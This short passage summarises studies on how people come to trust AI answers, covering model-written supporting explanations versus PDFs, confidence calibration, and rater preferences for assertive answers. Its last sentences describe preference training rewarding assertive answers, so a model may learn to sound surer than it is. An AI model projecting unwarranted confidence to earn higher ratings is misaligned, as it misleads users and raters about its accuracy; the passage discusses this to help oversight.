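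*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared different kinds of supporting information for AI answers. It found that people trusted the answering AI much more when a language model had also written the support than when they had a PDF to consult (d = 0.97). People who trusted the AI more also accepted more of its answers (r = .57). A company that wants its raters to catch mistakes should therefore probably give them original sources before giving them another model's explanation.

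Companies could also have models say they are sure only when their internal confidence is high. When Steyvers and colleagues simulated this using their data, people's confidence matched the model's accuracy better, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Ordinary preference training may discourage this. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, answers that seemed more assertive also got higher ratings for overall quality (r = .68), so a model that admits doubt could get lower ratings.
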